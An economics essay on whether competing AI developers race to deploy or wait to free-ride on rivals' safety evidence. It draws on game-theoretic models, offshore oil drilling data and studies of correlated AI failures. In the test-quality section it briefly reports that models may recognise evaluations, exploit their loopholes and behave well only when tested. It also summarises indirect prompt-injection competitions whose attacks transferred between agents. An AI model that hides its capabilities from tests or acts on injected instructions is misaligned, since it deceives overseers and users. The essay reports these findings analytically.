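The early deployer takes a risk to produce this evidence, because it is liable if its model is unsafe. Its rival sees the result without taking that risk, which economists call free-riding. The early deployer gains only a head start, which may be too small to make up for the risk.

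### When neither developer goes first

Free-riding is easiest to see when the correlation is perfect (ρ = 1). A developer that waits while its rival deploys doesn't need its own test, because the rival's experience shows whether both models are safe. Suppose again that the risk is 0.6, the tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe models, and δ and L both equal 1. An early deployer keeps only 55 per cent of the market when its rival arrives.

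If one firm deploys alone and its model is safe, it has the whole market in the first period and 55 per cent of it in the second. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1.55 − 0.6 = 0.02. The firm that follows gets 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 and takes no risk. If both deploy early, each gets 0.10, half the payoff of a developer with no rival.

If both firms wait, the calculation is the same as in the earlier race with perfectly correlated models, except that the weaker tests raise each firm's expected loss from 0.057 to about 0.131, so waiting is worth about 0.20 − 0.131 = 0.069 to each.

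| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| Firm deploys | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Each entry is the payoff of the firm choosing the row. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither deploys early, although both would earn more if both did. The earlier race was also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the tests are weaker and the head start is smaller, so each firm is tempted to wait instead of deploy. A firm that joined its rival in the first period would take on half of the expected loss, or 0.10, to gain extra market share worth only 0.02.

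A rival could solve the problem by paying a firm to go first. Going first lowers the firm's payoff by 0.049 and raises its rival's by 0.111, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, studied such bargaining between oil companies that learn from each other's wells. They found that companies drill too little when they think an area is unpromising and too much when they think it holds a large pool of oil. Bargaining over the information can prevent too little drilling if it is clear who owns the information, but it does not prevent too much drilling, because companies have reason to hide what they know. An AI developer would find it hard to claim ownership of the news that its public product had failed.

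Firms still have an incentive to wait when each firm with an unsafe model on the market pays the full liability instead of splitting it equally with the other. Waiting together is then worth 0.05 to each firm and going first alone is still worth 0.02, so neither goes first. The pair would earn the most, 0.20 in total, if exactly one firm went first. Full liability prevents both firms from racing in the cases described earlier, but it does not prevent this kind of waiting.

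### When one developer goes first

If the risk is slightly lower, at 0.55, and everything else is unchanged, one firm deploys first and the other follows. A firm that expects its rival to wait prefers to deploy, because it earns 0.148 by deploying alone and only 0.105 if both wait. If it expects its rival to deploy, it prefers to wait, since waiting earns it 0.203 and deploying too would earn it 0.175. The follower therefore earns more than the leader, 0.203 compared with 0.148.

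The two firms' combined profit is 0.35 whether one or both deploy in the first period, so having only one deploy early doesn't reduce it. One firm serving the whole market makes the same expected first-period loss as two firms sharing it make together, and with perfect correlation the firms learn as much from one trial as from two.

The firms still have to settle who goes first, and each would rather follow. If they cannot coordinate, each might choose at random. In the equilibrium where both do so, each deploys with about 61 per cent probability, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that neither goes first.

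With imperfect correlation, having only one early deployer lowers the pair's combined profit, because the second model may differ from the first. If the correlation is 0.9 in this example, there is again an equilibrium in which one firm leads, but the pair earns 0.344, compared with 0.375 if both deployed early. Some of the loss comes from cases in which the follower abandons a safe model because its rival's has failed. Choi and colleagues prove that the pair never earns more with one early deployer than with two, and earns the same only if the correlation or the tests are perfect.

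### The cost of keeping test results secret

In the joint-profit benchmark used here, the firms can agree on when to deploy but do not share their test results. This restriction matters a great deal in the example where neither firm goes first. If the models are unsafe and both firms wait, at least one firm releases its model unless both tests detect the fault. When each test detects 75 per cent of unsafe models, the chance that at least one is released is 44 per cent.

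If the firms instead pooled their results and released nothing unless both tests were clean, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent. Their combined profit from waiting would be 0.36, compared with 0.14 when they keep their results secret and 0.20 when they deploy early. An owner of both firms who could see both results would therefore wait, just as the rivals do. With perfect correlation and equally weighted periods, such an owner would also wait in every other case where neither firm deploys early in the model of Choi and colleagues.

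These figures assume that the two tests miss faults independently. Developers who use similar tests may miss the same faults, which makes a second test less useful. But even if both tests always gave the same result, waiting would be worth 0.25 to the pair in this example, still more than early deployment. The firms lack each other's test results here, and early deployment is an inefficient substitute for them.

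### Waiting for the rival to fail

Firms may also wait when their models have nothing in common. If a rival deploys early and its model proves unsafe, the rival leaves the market, and a firm that waited may face no competition in the second period. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the rival's exit rather than on its information.

Suppose the risk is still 0.6 and an early deployer still keeps 55 per cent of the market, but the correlation is zero and the tests catch 81 per cent of unsafe models. If its rival deploys early, a firm earns 0.223 by waiting and 0.220 by deploying early too. If its rival waits, the firm earns 0.213 by waiting and only 0.107 by deploying early. Each firm therefore waits whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both deployed early.

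A rival's early deployment makes waiting more attractive because it is certain to remove the rival's model if that model is unsafe. If the rival tested instead, an unsafe model would pass 19 per cent of the time and take half of the market. A firm that deployed at the same time as its rival could also benefit from the rival's failure, but it would bear half of the first-period loss. Deploying together lowers the firm's first-period payoff by 0.10 and raises its second-period payoff by slightly less.

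This kind of insufficient entry seems to matter less than the first. In the example, it costs each firm only about 3 per cent of its profit, and it arises only if the tests catch between about 80 and 82 per cent of unsafe models. A larger head start narrows that range.

### Whether society loses too

Waiting that reduces the firms' profits may still be good for the public. In the example with perfect correlation where neither firm goes first, early deployment gives society two periods of benefit if the models are safe, and the full harm D if they are not. Waiting gives it one period of benefit, and the harm arises only if an unsafe model gets past a test. With 1 + C as the total benefit of a safe model per period, the gain from early deployment is

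0.4(1 + C) − 0.3375D.

This is positive only if D is below about 1.19 times the total benefit, 1 + C. With the earlier values of C = 2 and D = 3, early deployment is worth 0.60 to society and waiting is worth 0.41, so the public loses from the firms' reluctance. If D is 4 instead, early deployment is worth nothing and waiting is worth 0.15, so the reluctance is useful. If D is more than about 1.52 times the total benefit, even releasing a model after one of these tests does more harm than good on average, and it would be best never to release it.

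The limit of 1.19 can also be expressed as a share of the aligning liability, D/(1 + C). The firms in the example pay 1, so their waiting hurts the public only if 1 is at least 84 per cent of that liability. If they pay a smaller share, they have too little reason to be careful, and the temptation to free-ride partly offsets this. Developers are likely to pay the smallest share for the largest harms, so free-riding may benefit the public in those cases.

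More generally, Choi and colleagues show that if the two periods count equally and the harm D is large enough, society does better when neither firm deploys early. This is because an unsafe model released early is certain to do harm, whereas a test might stop it.

The comparison can reverse if the second period counts for much more than the first (more than about 2.3 times as much in the example), because a later disaster then weighs more heavily. But the calculation assumes that firms that wait will release any model that passes its test. When D is very large, never releasing the model is better than either option, so the result is a weak argument for running a potentially catastrophic experiment early.

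Even where early deployment is better for society than waiting, it may not be the best option. With C = 2 and D = 3, pooling the two tests would be worth about 1.09 to society, compared with 0.60 from deploying early.

### When the harm cannot be undone

Early deployment loses its advantage if withdrawal fails even occasionally and the harm then repeats. In the example where neither firm goes first, early deployment raises the pair's combined profit from about 0.14 to 0.20. A failure rate of about one in ten is enough to eliminate this gain. If the firms can never withdraw an unsafe model, early deployment loses them 0.40 on average. The same one-in-ten failure rate also eliminates society's gain when C = 2 and D = 3.

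With two developers, however, the second may still learn from a disaster that the first cannot reverse, because it can cancel its own release if it has not yet deployed. The lesson is worth as much as the harm that the second release would have added. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, warning other developers could protect many patients. But if criminals have already obtained instructions for a weapon from a published model, cancelling the release of a second model may prevent very little further harm.

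A limited release, like the partial adoption that Gans considers, might preserve some of the benefit. It would reduce a company's expected loss, but the company would also win fewer customers, and its rivals might learn almost as much as from a full release. Companies could therefore still have an incentive to wait for a rival to deploy first.

### Experiments that others can watch

Economists have studied this problem more generally as strategic experimentation. In a model that Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published in 1999, several gamblers each have two slot machines, one with a known average payout and one with an unknown payout. All the unknown machines are alike, and every gambler can see the others' results. According to Hendricks and Porter's *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, each gambler is tempted to free-ride by letting the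 others try the unknown machine, but a gambler who gets a good result from it may encourage the others to try it too, which will provide more information later. This encouragement effect offsets only part of the free-riding.

Encouragement cannot arise in the two-period model of AI deployment, because a firm that deploys early learns all it needs to know about its only AI model. Real developers release a series of models. A company whose AI agent works well in public may lead its rivals to release more ambitious agents, and can then learn from their experience. This would give it another reason to deploy first.

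In 2005, Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps studied a version in which a single success proves that the unknown option is good. They found that free-riding leads to too little experimentation whenever players base their decisions only on their current beliefs about the option. Players do better in total by taking turns than by all experimenting at once at a reduced rate. In the AI example, having one firm lead and the other follow has a similar advantage over having both choose at random, because one firm always runs the trial.

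These gamblers cannot take each other's winnings, but an AI developer that deploys first may take some of its rival's customers. Models of strategic experimentation therefore leave out the main reason to hurry, which isolates the reasons for waiting.

### Evidence from offshore drilling

Oil exploration provides some of the clearest field evidence of free-riding. A well reveals something about neighbouring land, where another company may hold the rights. Researchers can observe both when companies drill and what they find.

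Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 leases off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company had five years to begin exploring its tract before the rights returned to the government. A well took about three months to drill and cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars. Only half of the explored tracts produced oil or gas commercially.

A company with a neighbour had good reason to wait before drilling. Drilled tracts were worth about $3.65 million each on average, so a three-month delay cost roughly $37,000 at an interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter. Seeing a neighbour's result first was worth about $750,000 on average, because it could save the company from drilling a dry well. Waiting was worthwhile if the neighbour had more than about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in the next quarter. In the equilibrium that Hendricks and Porter calculate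 for two neighbours, each has about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in every quarter before the last, and there is a 15 per cent chance that neither drills until the last quarter.

The actual pattern was broadly similar. Companies explored the most promising tracts early. The rate at which they drilled the remaining tracts then fell until the third year and jumped just before the leases expired. They never explored 24 per cent of the tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for the rights to each of these.

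A deadline can cause a late rush even without free-riding, so the jump alone does not prove free-riding. Hendricks and Porter argue that companies working together would have finished sooner, since they had time to drill many wells one after another. In most areas with more than ten tracts sold in the same year, companies were still starting to explore new tracts in the fifth year. In about 65 per cent of the smaller areas they had stopped before then, which suggests that a few neighbours could sometimes coordinate. The more direct evidence of learning is weaker. Companies drilled sooner where fewer of them held the leases, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

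Formal agreements between neighbours to share what lay beneath their tracts covered only 383 of the 2,255 leases. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies disagreed about how much each tract was worth, and that coordinating their drilling would have revealed how they interpreted seismic surveys, which could have weakened their position in later auctions. AI developers may have a similar reason to keep their test methods and results private.

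### How much free-riding costs

In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) estimated the loss using North Sea drilling records from 1964 to 1990. British rules generally let a company keep the results of a well confidential for five years, but companies behaved as if they saw 64 per cent of their rivals' results before publication. The correlation between the chances of success on two neighbouring licence blocks was about 0.47, and companies were more likely to explore where they held more of the surrounding blocks.

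Hodgson then simulated what companies would have done if they had expected to learn nothing more from their rivals. In the simulation, companies explored about a year and a half earlier and developed almost 70 per cent more blocks by 1990. The industry's surplus, its revenue minus the costs of exploration and production, rose by 52 per cent before discounting.

This simulation removes the incentive to wait by making companies believe, falsely, that their rivals will stop exploring. The rivals continue, and the companies still learn from their results. The 52 per cent therefore measures the loss from free-riding, but a regulator could not simply bring about this outcome. In another simulation, closer to the joint-profit benchmark, companies shared all their results and maximised their combined profit. They drilled about 2,200 exploration wells instead of 1,550, and the surplus, in 1964 values,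 more than doubled.

Sharing information without also coordinating the drilling has mixed effects. If companies saw all of each other's results but kept the same strategies, they would drill fewer wasted wells and the undiscounted surplus would rise by about 23 per cent. But knowing that every result will become public gives them more reason to wait. Hodgson's estimates of the overall effect conflict. In one simulation, perfect sharing lowers the discounted surplus by about 12 per cent once companies adjust their strategies. In another, ending the confidentiality period raises it by 28 per cent. The two changes should be nearly equivalent, so the evidence that free-riding reduces the surplus is stronger than the evidence that publishing results would make up for it.

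### From oil wells to AI models

The oil estimates are more likely to overstate than understate how long AI developers would wait for one another. An oil company that waits usually loses little more than interest, because a neighbour's well does not take its customers, whereas an AI developer that waits may lose users for good, and its model may be out of date by release.

Oil companies do have a reason to hurry when their tracts lie above the same reservoir, because one company can extract oil that the other would have sold. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, weighs this incentive against the benefit of waiting for a neighbour's results in the Gulf of Mexico. AI developers face a similar conflict. In the North Sea, companies had to divide the profits from a shared reservoir, so Hodgson's results mainly reflect the incentive to wait.

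It is also harder to learn about one AI model from another. Hodgson could estimate how the similarity between two wells declines with distance, but there is no comparable measure of which faults AI models share. Two models built with similar methods may fail in the same way on one task and differently on another. A developer that cannot tell how closely its model resembles its rival's has less reason to wait for the rival's results.

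Drilling differs from AI deployment most in who bears the losses from a failure. A company that drills a dry well bears the cost itself, so ending free-riding in Hodgson's simulations increases the industry's surplus without shifting the cost of dry wells to anyone else. An AI developer that releases an unsafe model may bear only a small part of the losses it causes. The drilling records are good evidence that companies delay costly experiments when they can learn from each other's, but they cannot show that the public would be better off if AI developers deployed sooner.

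## What decides which distortion appears: risk, head starts, shared flaws and test quality

Whether two developers race or wait for each other can depend on a few percentage points of risk or market share. Choi and colleagues map the outcomes when both periods count equally and an unsafe model costs its developer one period's profit (δ = L = 1). As before, firms that share the market also share the liability. In this case, competition distorts the timing only if the prior risk λ is above one half. Below that, even one period on the market is profitable on average, so both firms deploy immediately, as would a single owner of both.

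### The map of outcomes

As the risk rises above one half, the market moves from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then to no distortion. The risk at which insufficient entry replaces the race to the bottom depends on k, the market share that an early deployer keeps.

| Early deployer's share, k | Race to the bottom | Insufficient entry | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.52–0.73 | above 0.73 |
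| 0.60 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.55–0.73 | above 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.60–0.73 | above 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.64–0.73 | above 0.73 |

The boundary between racing and insufficient entry is k = λ/(2 − 2λ). It comes from the case of perfectly correlated models, where a firm can learn everything it needs from its rival's deployment. If the firm deploys alongside its rival instead of waiting, it takes on half of the expected first-period loss, which is λ − ½. In return, its second-period share rises from 1 − k to ½, which is worth (1 − λ)(k − ½). At a risk of λ = 0.6, the firm loses 0.10 in the first period, and the second-period gain offsets that loss when k is 0.75. The firm prefers to deploy alongside its rival if k is higher than that, and to wait if k is lower.

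At a risk of two-thirds, the firm would need the whole market to recover its loss, so the race regime ends there however large the head start. When the risk is above about 0.73 (exactly √3 − 1), any test good enough for both firms to rely on also makes waiting the best choice for the pair, so the rivals wait, as a single owner would.

A regime is a range of risks and head starts in which the distortion occurs for some but not all values of test quality and correlation. The next table shows this for a risk of 0.6 and perfectly correlated models. The firms are in the race regime when k is 0.9 and in the insufficient-entry regime when k is 0.55.

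| Unsafe models that each test catches | Best for the pair | Outcome if k = 0.9 | Outcome if k = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58–63% | Deploy early | Both deploy | One deploys, at no cost to the pair |
| 63–82% | Deploy early | Both deploy | Neither deploys: insufficient entry |
| 82–93% | Wait | Both deploy: race | Neither deploys |
| Above 93% | Wait | Both or neither | Neither deploys |

In each regime, the firms do what is best for them jointly over much of the range. (If the tests catch less than 58 per cent, two firms that had both waited would lose money by releasing every model that passed, and the map does not cover that case.)

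To draw the map, Choi and colleagues assume that when racing and waiting are both equilibria, the firms reach the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can also cause races in the insufficient-entry regime.

### The effect of head starts, correlation and tests

A larger head start makes racing more likely and insufficient entry less likely. It doesn't change which decisions would maximize the firms' joint profit, because it only determines how the two firms divide the second-period market. If the risk is above two-thirds, changing the size of the head start no longer moves the market from one regime to another.

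A higher correlation generally worsens whichever distortion is present. In the race regime, it raises the gain from going first. For example, if the risk is 0.6, k is 0.9 and the tests catch 90 per cent of unsafe models, both firms are certain to deploy early only if the correlation is above about 0.83. Below that, they might both wait.

With insufficient entry, a higher correlation makes the rival's record more informative and free-riding more tempting. At the same risk, with a k of 0.55 and tests that catch 75 per cent, neither firm deploys early if the correlation is above about 0.69. At lower correlations, both may again deploy early.

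The one exception occurs when a higher correlation reduces what the pair can learn from trying both models enough that the pair's best choice changes from deploying to waiting. The firms' reluctance to deploy is then no longer a distortion. At a risk of 0.6, this can happen only if the tests catch very close to 82 per cent of unsafe models.

Better tests can create or remove a distortion, because they make waiting more attractive to each firm and to the pair, but not to the same degree. In the table above, with a k of 0.9, improving the tests from 75 to 85 per cent creates a race, because the pair should now wait but the firms still deploy. Improving them to 95 per cent makes it possible for the firms to wait. With a k of 0.55, the same improvement from 75 to 85 per cent removes a distortion, because the firms were already waiting and waiting is now the right choice.

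When the risk is low and the head start is large, better tests can only make a race more likely. If the risk is 0.52 and k is above about 0.67, both firms deploy early however good their tests are. They do so even when the tests catch more than about 96 per cent of unsafe models, at which point the firms would jointly do better by waiting.

### How liability changes the range of risks

The map starts at a risk of 50 per cent because it sets L to 1. In general, distortions begin where λ exceeds 1/(1 + L), so a developer that would lose 99 periods' profit if its model proved unsafe reaches that point at a risk of 1 per cent. The lower threshold matters because few developers would consider releasing a model that was more likely than not to be unsafe.

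With perfectly correlated models, the position on the map depends only on the ratio of the expected liability, λL, to the expected profit from one period, 1 − λ. The race regime covers ratios from 1 to 2k, and insufficient entry covers ratios from 2k to 2, where distortions end. The next table converts these ratios into risks for k = 0.75.

| Liability, L | Distortions begin | Racing gives way to insufficient entry | Distortions end |
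|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

(With L at 1, distortions end at 67 per cent here and at 73 per cent in the first table because insufficient entry at the highest risks occurs only when the correlation is imperfect.)

Higher liability brings smaller risks into the range where competition can distort deployment decisions, because it gives firms a reason to wait. A firm with no reason to wait deploys immediately, whether or not it has a rival. A firm with a reason to wait might still deploy to keep its rival from getting ahead, or wait too long in the hope of learning from the rival.

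At the other extreme, when L is 0.1, two firms would immediately deploy models with a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a single owner of both would do the same.

The length of a period also matters, because L is measured in periods of profit. If a liability equals one year's profit, shortening the period from a year to a quarter raises L from 1 to 4 and lowers the starting point from 50 to 20 per cent. The other boundaries would also change, since a shorter first period usually means the second counts for more.

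### How large a head start is in AI markets

Market data do not show k directly, because k is the share an early deployer would keep if an equally good rival arrived later. The best available evidence is how quickly rivals have caught up and how easily customers can switch.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and in 2023 its developer, OpenAI, seemed to be pulling away from its rivals. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that followed. More than 120 foundation models came out between September 2023 and April 2024. By the autumn of 2024, about a year and a half after GPT-4's release, many rival models had passed its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model reportedly as capable as GPT-4 and trained for a tenth of the cost. OpenAI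 had itself overtaken an earlier leader, Google.

Asoni and colleagues explain why early leads in AI have not lasted as they did in web search and social media. People mostly use a chatbot alone, so it does not become more useful to them when others join. A conversation is also harder to learn from automatically than a click on a search result. And a newcomer can compete on price because developers charge for their best models. In a survey of business leaders, Asoni and colleagues found that companies tend to use several AI providers at once, probably to avoid dependence on one. These customers can quickly move work to a new model, which would keep k close to one half.

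This evidence is limited because a rival that matches a model's exam score has not necessarily won half its users, and nearly all recent models do well on MMLU. It also stops in early 2025. Three of the four authors had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on AI competition cases, and the fourth joined an advisory council at the AI developer Anthropic after collecting the data.

Choi and colleagues (2026) still consider a lasting head start plausible, partly because of user data. They cite the Portuguese competition authority, which stresses the value of unusual requests because developers struggle to anticipate them before release. Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, doubt that user data protects a leader once additional data stops improving the model. But data from unusual requests is the least likely to stop helping, since new ones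 keep appearing. Rivals' access to similar data also matters. Gans (2026) argued that market power in AI will depend largely on whether data is available across company boundaries.

AI-assisted research might produce a longer lead. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition among the leading developers but also argued that a laboratory with better models will build the next ones faster and could eventually dominate the market. Google said in late 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code, so this effect may already be stronger than it was when rivals caught up with GPT-4.

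However, a developer can use a model for its own research without releasing it. The model can write code during three months of testing, for example, so faster research is a reason to build a model early but only a weak reason to deploy it early. Faster research matters for k mainly if the developer needs revenue from deployment to pay for the research.

Switching costs are a better reason to deploy early, because they arise only once people use the product. They are probably higher for personal agents, which learn their users' habits, than for chatbots that answer separate questions. Asoni and colleagues also expect that products built around personal or company data could bring back the lasting advantages that earlier internet companies had. For businesses that use several models, k seems likely to be closer to one half than to 1, and it seems likely to be higher for personal agents.

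### How often AI models fail together

The correlation ρ measures how much more often two models are both unsafe than if their risks were independent. Nobody can observe this for catastrophic failures, so researchers have studied mistakes and attacks that are common enough to count.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

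These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, which is closer to ρ. Random picking is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address both problems. They gave ten sets of questions to 38 models, five times each. They judged how alike two models wrote by how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. Among comparisons where at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the rate expected by chance, given how often other models chose each question's wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was about 0.17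 for the pairs that wrote most alike and about 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike.

The correlation in this study is clearly positive but small. It probably understates ρ, because when nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the calculation attributes part of that agreement to chance, whereas a developer would regard it as a shared flaw. The measure also ignores cases where both models fail, but in different ways.

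A study of forecasting found a much higher figure, but it is weak evidence of shared flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, so two forecasters with nothing in common would have perfectly correlated errors if both gave every event a 50 per cent chance. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

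Programming gives a more direct measure, because a program either passes a test or fails it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

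Deliberate attacks matter more for misuse. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides possible prompts into a grid of 625 kinds and compares where five models fail. In each pair of models, both failed on between 48 and 69 per cent of the kinds on which at least one failed. This overlap was largest between the Meta and Mistral models, while pairs of the three Anthropic models overlapped by 48 to 55 per cent. But two unrelated models that each failed on 70 per cent of the grid would overlap by 54 per cent by chance.

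*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which researchers took attacks that had worked on one AI agent and tried them on the others. Many worked again, and attacks on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well. This is better evidence of shared flaws than a count of which models contestants broke. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) acknowledges that a later competition may exaggerate how far attacks transfer, because contestants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

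Transferable attacks give developers a reason to wait that the economic model of Choi and colleagues leaves out. When users find a way to misuse a rival's model, a developer that has not yet deployed can try the same attack on its own model and fix any flaw it finds. In the economic model, the developer can only release or abandon its AI model. Being able to fix flaws makes waiting more valuable, even if the correlation between the models' flaws is modest.

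Some developers also train new models on the output of a few leading ones, a technique called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that distillation spreads weaknesses from one model to many. Distillation may also help rivals catch up, which would shrink the leader's head start. A smaller head start favours insufficient entry over premature deployment, whereas more closely correlated flaws tend to worsen whichever distortion is present.

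### How much tests miss

Estimating β requires knowing how many unsafe models passed their tests, including those whose faults have not yet been discovered. The evidence therefore shows where tests fall short but does not give a percentage.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before deployment has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Longer testing of the same kind does not solve this problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will keep passing.

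Some test results are also inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, an option the economic model does not include.

When many outsiders attack a model, they still find weaknesses. The 2026 competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, though many of the later successes may have been variations on earlier ones. These successes don't prove that a developer's tests failed, since the developer may have known of the weaknesses and misjudged whether to release the model.

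Shared flaws can make tests worse, too. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The overrating was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. A developer that relies on such a grader will tend to miss flaws its model shares with others. Tests also usually examine models one at a time, so they don't reveal which weaknesses rival models share.

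Overall, β is probably high for common faults that a test can reproduce and much lower for rare or concealed ones. For the most serious harms, tests may be so weak that developers would ignore them, in which case the map would not apply.

### Where AI developers may be on the map

If k is only slightly above one half and the correlation is positive but moderate, the map suggests that too much waiting is a more likely distortion than racing. Suppose that k is 0.55, the correlation is 0.3, the risk is 0.6 and L is 1. If the tests catch between about 40 and 56 per cent of unsafe models, both firms deploy early, which is best for the pair. If the tests catch more than about 83 per cent, both wait, which is also best. For nearly all values in between, the pair does best if both deploy. Both firms will deploy if each expects the other to, but otherwise they may both wait because neither wants to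 go first alone.

A race becomes more likely if personal agents make customers reluctant to switch. For perfectly correlated models, the race regime covers ratios of expected liability to expected profit from 1 to 1.1 when k is 0.55, and from 1 to 1.6 when k is 0.8. These ranges still assume that firms sharing the market also share the liability.

The largest uncertainty is whether competition distorts the timing of most AI releases at all. A developer that sees a 5 per cent chance that its model is unsafe has a reason to wait only if failure would cost it more than 19 periods' profit. For many ordinary releases, failure would probably cost less than that, and a developer without any rival would deploy just as soon. Releases that could ruin the company are more likely to meet the condition, but λ and β are hardest to estimate for these releases, and L depends on what a court could collect.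 The evidence on head starts gives some reason to expect insufficient entry rather than a race when competition does distort the timing, but it does not establish how often that happens.

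## Races in which one developer's disaster ruins them all

In the two-firm deployment game, a firm that waits is safe from its rival's mistake and may profit from it. But some of the most feared harms from AI, such as losing control of a system more capable than its makers, would also hurt firms that did not cause them. Economists model such a harm as a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that ruins every developer, no matter which one causes it.

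When the hazard is shared, waiting no longer protects a firm from the loss if its rival deploys. Waiting for information no longer helps either, because a firm ruined by its rival's failure cannot use the lesson. The only remaining reason to wait is that it might make the disaster less likely. Whether it does depends on what the rival does next, and the models reach different conclusions mostly because they differ on how the rival responds.

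### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early formal account of the problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

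Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and a safe victory by a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. If two teams are equally capable, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. If one team leads by 0.3, it can keep its safety level at 0.3 and still win, but at any higher level the other team could win by taking fewer precautions. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

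The race is less dangerous if the teams mind losing less. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a team as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The trailing team could still win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would do equally well by losing, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of getting half the value. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" for how much a team minds losing to a rival, and find that more enmity can increase the danger.

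They also find that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, which they call surprising. A team that knows it is close behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use the information to reward a rival for being careful.

### Why a shared loss may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether a large enough disaster would make two developers of artificial general intelligence wait. Let V be the value of the prize, p the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and R the loss that a disaster causes each developer. The first to deploy keeps a share k of the prize. Its expected payoff is

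kpV − (1 − p)R − I,

and the expected payoff of the developer that comes second is

(1 − k)pV − (1 − p)R.

A developer's expected loss from the disaster, (1 − p)R, is the same whether it goes first or second, so this loss doesn't affect the choice between them. Going first is better if (2k − 1)pV is greater than I, however large R is.

For example, suppose that the winner takes everything (k = 1), the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and a disaster costs each developer 100. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between these values, a developer deploys at an expected loss to keep its rival from doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster costs each developer 1,000 instead, the lower limit stays at 12.5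 and the upper limit rises to 262.5.

The next table shows the expected payoffs if the prize is worth 20.

| Outcome | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys first | −14 | −194 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is worth 6 more than going second in both columns, which is Tan's result. But both developers would do best if neither deployed, so a developer that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. The larger the disaster, the more it would lose by deploying. This is the stag hunt from the deployment game, with much higher stakes.

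Tan deliberately leaves out the last row. In his model the race is already under way, and each developer assumes that its rival will deploy if it does not. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND report in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon let two players decide whether to race at all, and found that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from the disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

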